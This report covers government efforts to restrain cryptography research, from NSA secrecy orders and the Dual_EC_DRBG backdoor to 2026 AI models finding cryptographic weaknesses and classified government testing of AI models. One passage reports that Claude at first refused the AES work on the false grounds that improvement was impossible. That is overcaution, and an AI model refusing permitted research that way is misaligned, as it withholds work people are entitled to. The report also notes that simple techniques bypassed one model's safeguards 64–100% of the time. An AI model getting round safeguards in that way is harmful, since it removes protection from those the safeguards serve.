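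The NSA argued for restraint because a published method could help a foreign government build codes that the agency couldn't break, or alert it to weaknesses in the codes it already used. Publication could also endanger American equipment, some of which had been in service since soon after the Second World War. The agency feared that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through a voluntary system. Davida, who served on the study group and voted against its plan, thought that voluntary review could become compulsory and that basic research was too hard to separate from work on real codes. Wallerstein argued that restraint could also harm security, because banks and other businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage. Inman later came to agree with much of this criticism. Sean (2015), in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars*, quotes him as saying that he should have asked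 how quickly researchers could make their systems available.

### The hydrogen bomb article and Bernstein's program

The legal case for stopping publication was strongest for nuclear weapons, because information about their design is "born secret". In early 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He accepted that a wrong decision against the magazine would infringe its constitutional rights, but said a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

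The government's best argument was that an article combining the facts could save another country years of failed attempts, even if each fact was available somewhere. The defence answered that competent scientists could combine them from public documents. In one affidavit, which the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, experts located the basic "secret" in eleven lines of the manuscript.

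The government weakened its own position as it tried to contain the information. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, an investigator for the defence found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and officials then reclassified the reports and closed the library. Warren answered the magazine's request to lift the injunction in an opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. Newspapers then published the supposed secret, and the government dropped the case in September. The case had delayed the article by about six months and drawn worldwide attention to a technical argument in a small political magazine.

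The fight over export rules lasted much longer. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence, and they accepted that the paper was exempt only after he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the constitution, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules enough that most people could post encryption code on the internet after notifying officials. The case ended in 2003, when the government assured the court that it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

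The agencies saw every foreign user of strong encryption as a potential loss of intelligence, and export controls delayed some of that loss. Critics argued that foreigners could easily get encryption elsewhere. By the NSA's own account, a March 1994 study had counted 1,952 products in 33 countries. The controls held back Bernstein's program for more than seven years and affected products for even longer. To sell abroad, American companies built deliberately weak encryption into their software, and many servers still accepted it in 2015. The 512-bit primes that Adrian and colleagues broke that year were left over from those rules.

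These cases probably understate how well restraint can work, because the public doesn't hear about an inventor who obeys a secrecy order for twenty years. Davida, Merkle and *The Progressive* became famous because somebody objected and eventually won.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

An agency that cannot stop people from using encryption may still influence which encryption they use. Most encryption systems need random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. A computer makes them with a generator, a procedure that turns a secret internal number into random-looking output and then replaces that number with a new one. In 2006 NIST included a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG in an official standard. The NSA had promoted it, and its two fixed constants, P and Q, came with no explanation of how they were chosen.

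The danger is easiest to see in a toy version that uses the same arithmetic as Williamson's key agreement. In this version, Q is 3, P is 11, and the generator divides each result by 17 and keeps only the remainder. If the secret internal number is 6, the generator raises 3 to the power 6 and outputs the remainder, 15. It then raises 11 to the power 6, and the remainder, 8, becomes its next internal number.

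An ordinary observer sees only the 15. But the person who chose the constants may have made P by raising Q to the power 7 (3 to the power 7 leaves 11). Someone who did that can raise the output, 15, to the power 7 and get 8, the next internal number. They can then predict every later output, starting with 3 to the power 8, which leaves 16. This works because raising 3 to the power 6 and then 7 gives the same answer as raising it to the power 7 and then 6.

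The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve instead of small numbers, and no published method for ordinary computers could find the hidden relation from P and Q in any reasonable time. The generator also drops 16 bits from each output, so someone who knows the relation has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, publicly warned about this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They pointed out that whoever picked the constants could know the relation, but they accused nobody. Many cryptographers assumed the warning hardly mattered because the generator was so slow that few engineers would choose it. However, RSA Security had made it the default in a widely used software package. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included making the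 generator the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product.

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to describe a secret NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. The *Times* linked the programme to the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the generator within days and removed it from its draft standard in April 2014, almost seven years after the warning. Nobody has published the hidden relation between the standard's constants or proved that the NSA has it, so the case for a deliberate backdoor rests on the leaked documents, the unexplained constants and the way the agency promoted the generator. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former head of research, called the agency's failure to drop support for the generator after 2007 "regrettable".

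In principle a backdoor of this kind suits an agency with two jobs, because only the holder of the hidden relation can use it and the encryption remains strong against everyone else. But in December 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, discovered that an intruder had tampered with its code. Juniper's products used the generator with a different Q, and the intruder had replaced that constant in 2012. Anyone who knew the relation for the new constant could then decrypt customers' private network traffic without knowing the NSA's secret.

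### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. NSA cryptologists helped design machines with encryption that looked secure but that American and German analysts could break. More than 120 countries bought from the company. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported the operation in February 2020, drawing on the two agencies' internal histories.

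By the agencies' account, the operation was worth far more than it cost. It let the United States follow Iranian communications during the hostage crisis of 1979 and gave Britain information about Argentina's forces in the Falklands War. But the customers included friendly governments, and most employees did not know whom they worked for. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman who knew nothing of the arrangement, and held him for nine months. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western ties and never bought its machines. The deception therefore worked best on states that trusted Swiss neutrality and lacked the expertise to check the equipment.

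### Keeping software flaws secret

An agency that keeps a software flaw secret can also leave users wrongly believing that the software is safe.

The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to an office run by the NSA, which alerts the other participants. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and agree with the proposed treatment. Officials from ten departments and agencies then weigh how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence it might provide. If they cannot agree, they vote. They are supposed to review each retained flaw every year, but agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can keep a flaw out of the process.

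The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Critics objected that the percentage did not show how serious the rest were or how long the agency had used a flaw before disclosing it. Years later, the government released its first public report, in which the journalist Kim Zetter found that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. The report did not give the number it kept secret.

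The most damaging known case involved EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to the *Washington Post*, the NSA used it for more than five years. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix. Defenders of keeping such flaws secret can point out that the tool produced valuable intelligence and that a fix was available before the attack. Critics say the theft showed that an agency cannot assume it will remain the only user of a flaw.

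Much of the disagreement is about how often others independently find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret stockpile each year. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate at 15 to 20%, using public reports of flaws rather than a private collection. If the rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw within five years is about 25% on the RAND estimate and 56 to 67% on the other.

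AI models have probably made both estimates too low. The models now find so many flaws that the Trump administration has created a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check reports and coordinate fixes with companies, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Software companies and foreign states can run similar searches, so a flaw that an agency withholds today is likely to stay secret for less time than in 2017.

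### Why true advice gets discounted

An agency will deny a backdoor whether or not one exists, so its denial gives outsiders almost no information. In 1978 a Senate committee cleared the NSA of tampering with DES, but it published only a short summary of a classified inquiry. Suspicion of the S-boxes lasted until outside researchers could test them against differential cryptanalysis.

The 2013 revelations made such doubts much harder to answer. That June the NSA published two small, fast ciphers called Simon and Speck, which it later proposed as international standards. Experts from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, resisted, and some cited Dual_EC_DRBG as a reason. The agency withdrew the weakest versions, but the standards committee dropped the rest in 2018. Published attacks have broken only shortened versions of the two ciphers, so the committee may have rejected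 sound designs because the NSA made them.

Engineers made a similar choice about elliptic curves. The NSA had generated the constants for NIST's standard curves without fully explaining their origin. Nobody has found a weakness in them, but many programmers moved to a curve designed by Daniel Bernstein, who had justified every choice in its design. Switching curves had little downside, but engineers who hesitated to adopt elliptic curves at all were left with the vulnerable shared 1,024-bit primes.

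Engineers can distrust an agency's advice and still use it. The NSA considers the new post-quantum methods, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, strong enough to use alone. Germany's information security agency recommends combining them with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. This takes slightly more computation and adds some complexity, but an engineer who does it doesn't have to decide whether the NSA is telling the truth.

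## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography?

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published two attacks on cryptography that Claude had found, in enough detail for outsiders to test them. In December Anthropic and its rival OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, but withheld almost all other details. In both cases the US government saw the results before the public did. The companies may also have told the NSA something about cryptography that it did not already know, which would be unusual.

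### The July attacks

HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the third round of NIST's contest to choose such schemes and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours.

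The scheme relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, HAWK hides a familiar grid by rotating it, and a forger has to work out the rotation. This is easy on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions the known methods take far too long. Some grids have symmetries, which are changes that leave the pattern as it was, like a quarter turn of graph paper. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry would help a forger who could find it. Mythos found one in HAWK's lattice, using tools that specialists already knew.

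Cryptographers had expected a full attack on HAWK-256, the smallest version, to take 2^64 steps. The new attack takes 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. It is still impractical against the larger versions, but HAWK's designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the lost security, and small keys were much of the scheme's appeal.

The other attack is on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. The common version scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and researchers attack shortened versions to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos improved an attack on the seven-round version in which the attacker builds a huge table of intermediate results and searches it for matches. At one stage, the best earlier attack had to try 256 guesses and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint that is the same for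 every guess, so the attacker no longer has to try them all. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with further improvements the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than before.

This is a much smaller advance than the one against HAWK. The attacker must still get the target to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages (about 40 million trillion trillion) and then do about 2^89 further operations. Nobody could do either, and the full ten-round cipher is as safe as it was before.

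Outsiders could check the HAWK attack much more easily than the AES attack. Anthropic released code for the HAWK attack, so anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. HAWK's designers had received the attack in June. Nobody can run the AES attack, so readers have to work through the mathematics. Mythos took about a week to produce it, and two Anthropic researchers who were not cryptographers then spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that it was right. Anthropic published the paper along with the model's reasoning at the decisive step.

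Each result cost about $100,000 in computing charges. With a comparable model, an agency with the NSA's budget could pay for thousands of such searches and would need few specialists to run them. The person who supervised the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Claude at first refused to try AES on the grounds that improvement was impossible, until the researcher sent a few blunt messages asking for something worth publishing.

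Anthropic also mentioned attacks that it had not finished studying. One recovers the key from a 13-round version of LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack needed 2^86 steps. The company ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences, and said it hoped universities, companies and governments would discuss the question.

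### Rumours and the lattice papers

By late November, many people believed that AI models had already found weaknesses in internet cryptography. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, dates the start of public alarm to 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major cryptographic discoveries. Over the following weekend, a rumor spread that Anthropic had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the kind of encryption used to protect online banking. Elon Musk said he had heard something similar from a few people, and Anthropic's share price rose 15%, according to Metz in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. Nearly two dozen cryptographers set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess any findings that were released.

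A man who said Anthropic had briefed him posted a hash of the title of its forthcoming paper. Others could learn the title from the hash only by guessing it, and someone had guessed it by the next morning.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The main one describes how a quantum computer could solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. The method beats older ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reported that Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer and member of the review group, said the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of the standards. The number 2^1000 is itself far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Because the papers were public, the NCSC,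 IBM and independent cryptographers could all examine the same mathematics, and they agreed that it posed no practical danger.

The papers also made the next announcement harder to interpret. When the NSA warned on 2 December about discoveries by AI companies, Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* gave Anthropic's lattice research as an example. Anyone without inside knowledge could reasonably have read the warning that way. But a US official said the same day that the warning concerned a different discovery, the Hindustan Times reported, and three days later the companies confirmed that the two were unrelated.

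### What each public statement revealed

Four official accounts of the withheld discoveries appeared within four days. The NSA addressed its advisory to the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks. The advisory referred to several unnamed AI companies' discoveries, which affect encryption that businesses and government agencies now use, according to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. The agency used the phrase "significant threat" for the AI discoveries and quantum computing together, so the phrase doesn't measure the danger from AI alone.

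The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reported that the three bodies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". The three bodies did not name the affected systems.

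Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that there had been a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NCSC's written statement was more guarded. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, referred there only to the American advisory and a threat to "certain forms" of cryptography.

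On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement identifying themselves as the companies. They had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which means better programming cannot remove them.

| | NSA | Three US agencies | NCSC | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 December | 2 December | 3 December | 5 December |
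| Who made the discovery | Unnamed AI companies | Unnamed US AI companies | Not stated | Both companies, separately |
| Where the weakness lies | Encryption now in use | Some cryptography now in use | Algorithms now in use | The mathematics behind some internet cryptography |
| How serious it is | "Significant threat", together with quantum computing | No immediate and widespread threat | Agrees with the US agencies | No immediate threat to the public |
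| Timetable | Accelerate immediately | No dates | Highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 | Their own systems by mid-2027 |

These accounts do not contradict one another, but their wording leaves many possibilities open. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few valuable targets, or become widespread in several years. The companies ruled out an immediate threat "to the public", but a foreign ministry whose messages a rival state would spend heavily to read could still face one.

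The timetables may be more informative because delay and haste both cost money. OpenAI and Anthropic, where people know what the models found, now plan to finish moving their own systems several years earlier than they had intended. The NCSC kept its existing dates. Whitehouse called them sufficient, although he said organisations that could move faster should do so, and he noted that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. The NCSC would probably not have kept a 2035 deadline if it expected criminals to break bank encryption next spring. But the two companies hold unusually valuable secrets and control their own software, so other organisations may not need to move as quickly.

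### The request to stop

The government had been trying to contain the research before the rumours began. Drawing on other newspapers' reporting, Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency asked both companies to pause the work and to continue only through small, tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it. The *Financial Times* linked the request to the unpublished discovery rather than the lattice papers.

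VandeHei (2026) gave a broader account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in Axios on 6 December. Private talks had been going on since the summer and involved at least three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause.

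It is uncertain whether the companies paused. Reuters reported that three had, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all three did. The news agency AFP said the joint statement appeared to confirm that tests were continuing, in a story Khaleej Times published as *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). AFP relied on a sentence about the futility of slowing legitimate research, which it presented as the companies' own view. In the full text, OpenAI and Anthropic attributed that point to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. They also wrote, in the present tense, that they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, which is better evidence that tests were continuing.

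The accounts could all be partly right. If a company has most of its researchers stop work but lets six continue under NSA supervision, one reporter may hear that work has paused and another that it has continued. A company could also keep measuring what a new model can do but stop developing the attacks it finds.

All these reports describe a request. Under the classification rules, a discovery that a company makes with its own model and money does not become secret just because the NSA wants it to. The agency is reportedly considering stricter rules that would require researchers to have security clearances for such work and give the NSA a first look at their findings. No official text is public, so it is unclear what legal authority the rules would rest on or whether they would apply to universities.

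### The case for restricting the research

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A thief would not need the model or the computing power that produced the result. The HAWK attack took 60 hours to find, but its central idea is one symmetry, which a specialist could describe in a few pages. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* raised the same concern about theft from AI companies, because people using AI have recently shown that these companies can be hacked.

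Restriction also gives defenders time. A manufacturer can fix a software flaw with an update, often within weeks, but a mathematical weakness requires system owners to replace the algorithm everywhere it appears. The NSA singled out the signature checks that devices perform on their own basic software. Some of these checks are built into the hardware, so the owner may have to buy a new device. The Trump administration has moved the deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and from January 2027 new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. If the companies had published a practical attack in December 2026, attackers could have used it for years against equipment that had not been replaced.

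These reasons support withholding a method more strongly than they support stopping the search for one. They may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, since a rival could match the dates to particular models and estimate how capable a model has to be to make such discoveries. The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including the commercial ones, from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

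### The case against restriction

The most prominent opponent is Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it, and that slowing legitimate researchers will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The attack on HAWK supports the first point because it came before anyone had adopted the scheme. The December findings support the second because two rival companies found weaknesses independently within a few months. They did not say whether they had found the same one, but a third laboratory with a similar model could presumably find weaknesses too.

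A pause would also leave defenders knowing less about the replacements. The new standards depend on mathematics that researchers have studied for less time than RSA, and Anthropic said its own lattice results had slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If researchers stop looking, a government could spend years moving to a standard with a flaw that an AI model would have found in a week. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they spent on each. Reports of failed attacks would help engineers choose between standards, and publishing them would usually give attackers little help.

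Requiring clearances could also exclude many researchers at American AI companies, because they are foreign citizens and the United States normally grants clearances only to its own. The rule could shut scientists out of projects they had started, much as a 1978 secrecy order stopped George Davida from describing his own invention. Those projects would lose some of the people best able to find mistakes in them.

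Giving the NSA a first look would raise the old conflict between its two jobs, protecting communications and intercepting foreign ones. Until everyone has upgraded, an agency that knows of a weakness can use it to read foreign messages. The NSA told the world to move to new encryption, even though it will eventually lose some of that access as a result. This is good evidence that it put defence first, or at least that it expected other states to find the weakness soon.

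Secrecy can also make a warning less persuasive. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that organisations considering post-quantum encryption accept that the threat is real but ask whether the work could wait a few more years. The companies and agencies warning them can't share their most convincing evidence. The NSA had the same difficulty when it recommended elliptic curves without giving detailed reasons, and many engineers hesitated.

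Observers disagree about who was to blame for the November rumours. The mathematician Elliot Glazer said that Anthropic had caused needless panic by keeping a harmless lattice paper secret for weeks. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, blamed the commentators who would not wait, and thought the review group's quick assessment was the most useful part of the episode. Glazer's complaint is fair for that paper, which did not need to be kept secret. It is weaker as a general rule, because Anthropic and OpenAI were also withholding results that affected cryptography in use, and outsiders could not tell the two kinds apart.

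### What an outsider could conclude on 6 December

An outside security researcher could be confident that the weaknesses were real. Two competing companies and the agencies of two governments had vouched for them, although the British may have relied on what the Americans showed them.

The researcher could also work out roughly where the weaknesses lay. Post-quantum standards replace public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves but leave ciphers such as AES in place, so advice to hurry the change would make little sense if the weakness were in AES. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him. Asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." However, Bloomingbit relayed a *Financial Times* report that the research had not broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Both accounts can be true if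 the discovery weakens RSA without making an attack practical, or if it concerns only elliptic curves and Prince was advising caution.

On 3 December, Google and Mozilla gave a further hint when they announced that they would move away from P-256, one of the standard elliptic curves whose constants the NSA generated. The announcement is weak evidence that the models had found a backdoor. The companies described weaknesses in the mathematics that had always existed, which does not sound like a planted flaw, and there was already a reason to retire P-256, since a large quantum computer would break it.

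Outsiders could not work out how much computation an attack would take, and this matters more than anything else the companies withheld. With published methods, breaking P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack a million times faster would still need about 2^108, which no computer on Earth could finish. An attack that halved the exponent, roughly as Mythos did with HAWK, would need 2^64, which a wealthy state could manage. Every official statement is compatible with an attack anywhere between these two. Adrian and colleagues could estimate the cost of breaking shared primes in 2015 because they knew the best published method, but in this case the method is secret.

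Outsiders also could not tell whether the agencies already knew about the weakness. Whitehouse, who works for a part of GCHQ, called the discovery new and said it might have been unexpected. But GCHQ's code-breakers may not tell him everything, and he could not reveal an older secret if they did. The NSA's alarm would make equal sense if the result had surprised the agency or if the agency had used the weakness for years and now expected China to find it.

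The researcher could still give sound advice. The review group recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations, much as Germany's information security agency does. This protects new messages whether the next weakness is found in elliptic curves or lattices, but not messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

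## Who sees the results when governments test AI models?

Government testers were examining unreleased AI models long before the December cryptography findings, and for a short time they published their findings on some American models. Since June 2026, the most sensitive tests have had a separate classified process, in which the NSA's director has the final say.

### CAISI's open reports

In 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its staff access to major new models before and after release. In a typical test, staff give a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and count how many it completes. In November and December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

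The agreements made no provision for public transparency and did not include every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Publication was optional, so a result could reach only the developer and the government.

A report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is an example of what the public learns when a government test result is published. The company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026 with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone could test it without permission. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it nine days later. It rated the model as similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI also found that the model's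 safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software, and it explained its methods in appendices. Readers also learn something about American models from such comparisons, but only about those already on sale.

### The classified benchmark

President Trump created the other route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

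The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The order's wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, rules on each model, or both. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to cover individual models. NIST, the civilian agency that contains CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the director does not have to consult it about the determination.

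Taking part is voluntary, and the order creates no licensing requirement. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected hospitals and banks on 31 March and to sell it to the public in May. The company can ask officials whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can let the government use it from 1 March, because the order provides for access up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners". In this example, the government gets access about two months before the public does. Officials can also help choose the partners. The Congressional Research Service warned that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if officials drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short.

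Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which gives nobody outside government a right to see them. The company's access agreement must also include suitable confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. A result can therefore stay private to protect a company's trade secrets even if it contains nothing classified. The company can still publish the results of its own tests, since those do not belong to the government.

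### Has CAISI stopped publishing?

Days after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, in a story the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. A month earlier, White House officials had made CAISI take down a notice about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The removal hid little about Microsoft's agreement, which the company described on its own blog in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

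The halt was narrower than it first sounded. The GLM-5.2 report came out on 17 July, two weeks before the order's deadline for the classified process. The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out later that month. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, followed on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). By 24 November, NIST's list of publications also included guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models.

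Yet on 8 November the Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Both accounts could be true if AP meant research on American models, because every assessment of a particular model on NIST's list since June concerns a Chinese one. The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks among the centre's jobs, along with work alongside the intelligence agencies, but it does not commit the centre to publishing what it finds.

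An innocent reason to publish on Chinese models is that once a company releases a model's weights, a government report reveals little that others could not find out. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, tested GLM-5.3 themselves and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But publishing on Chinese models is also politically useful, because the centre's duties include helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Whatever its scientific merits, the finding that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models on cyber ability was convenient for that purpose.

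### What happens to an American model before release

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the government's policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details.

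Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme. Outsiders who could not see the test therefore also could not find out which developers had agreed to it. The NSA's wish for access to "all" models also goes further than the planned framework, which Politico reported would cover only American developers' top products.

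The government had already intervened openly against two companies. It forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

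VandeHei wrote in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He named no source, model or date. Some of these may be the Anthropic and OpenAI models whose troubles were already public, so his report does not establish that the government has secretly blocked others. The legal basis is also unclear, because the order gives officials no power to forbid a release. They could instead use export controls, as they did against Anthropic, or make a request that a company would be reluctant to refuse.

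Reporters disagree about who in government can do this work. VandeHei thinks only the NSA has the skill and staff to test the top models thoroughly. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. The NSA and CAISI may differ mostly in size, since tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound and CAISI receives $10 million a year.

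On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the whole federal effort on AI. Clayton, who oversees the NSA among other duties, will lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office among the other members. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that the appointments showed the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy.

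The task force could also be fairly open. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and the Federal Trade Commission is a consumer protection agency. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) found that the task force was concentrating on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, which doesn't depend on classified testing. What happened at CAISI better supports Toh's concern. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the office might soften findings to please the industry. Others hoped the closer connection would bring the centre more money.

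### Where each result stops

The order and reporting on it suggest the following about who sees the results when an unreleased American model goes through the classified process. Some entries are uncertain because the framework is secret.

| Group | What it can learn | What it may never see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own tests, and probably its model's official result | The test tasks and other companies' results |
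| The developer's staff without clearances | The company's own tests | Possibly even the official result for their own model |
| Other companies | Early use of the model, if officials and the developer choose them as partners | The threshold and the reasons for it |
| Academics | Published reports, and anything officials decide to share | The criteria and most results |
| Congress | What officials tell its committees, in classified briefings if necessary | A regular unclassified summary, which the order does not require |
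| Foreign governments | Public reports, their own tests, and whatever Washington shares | The classified results, in most cases |

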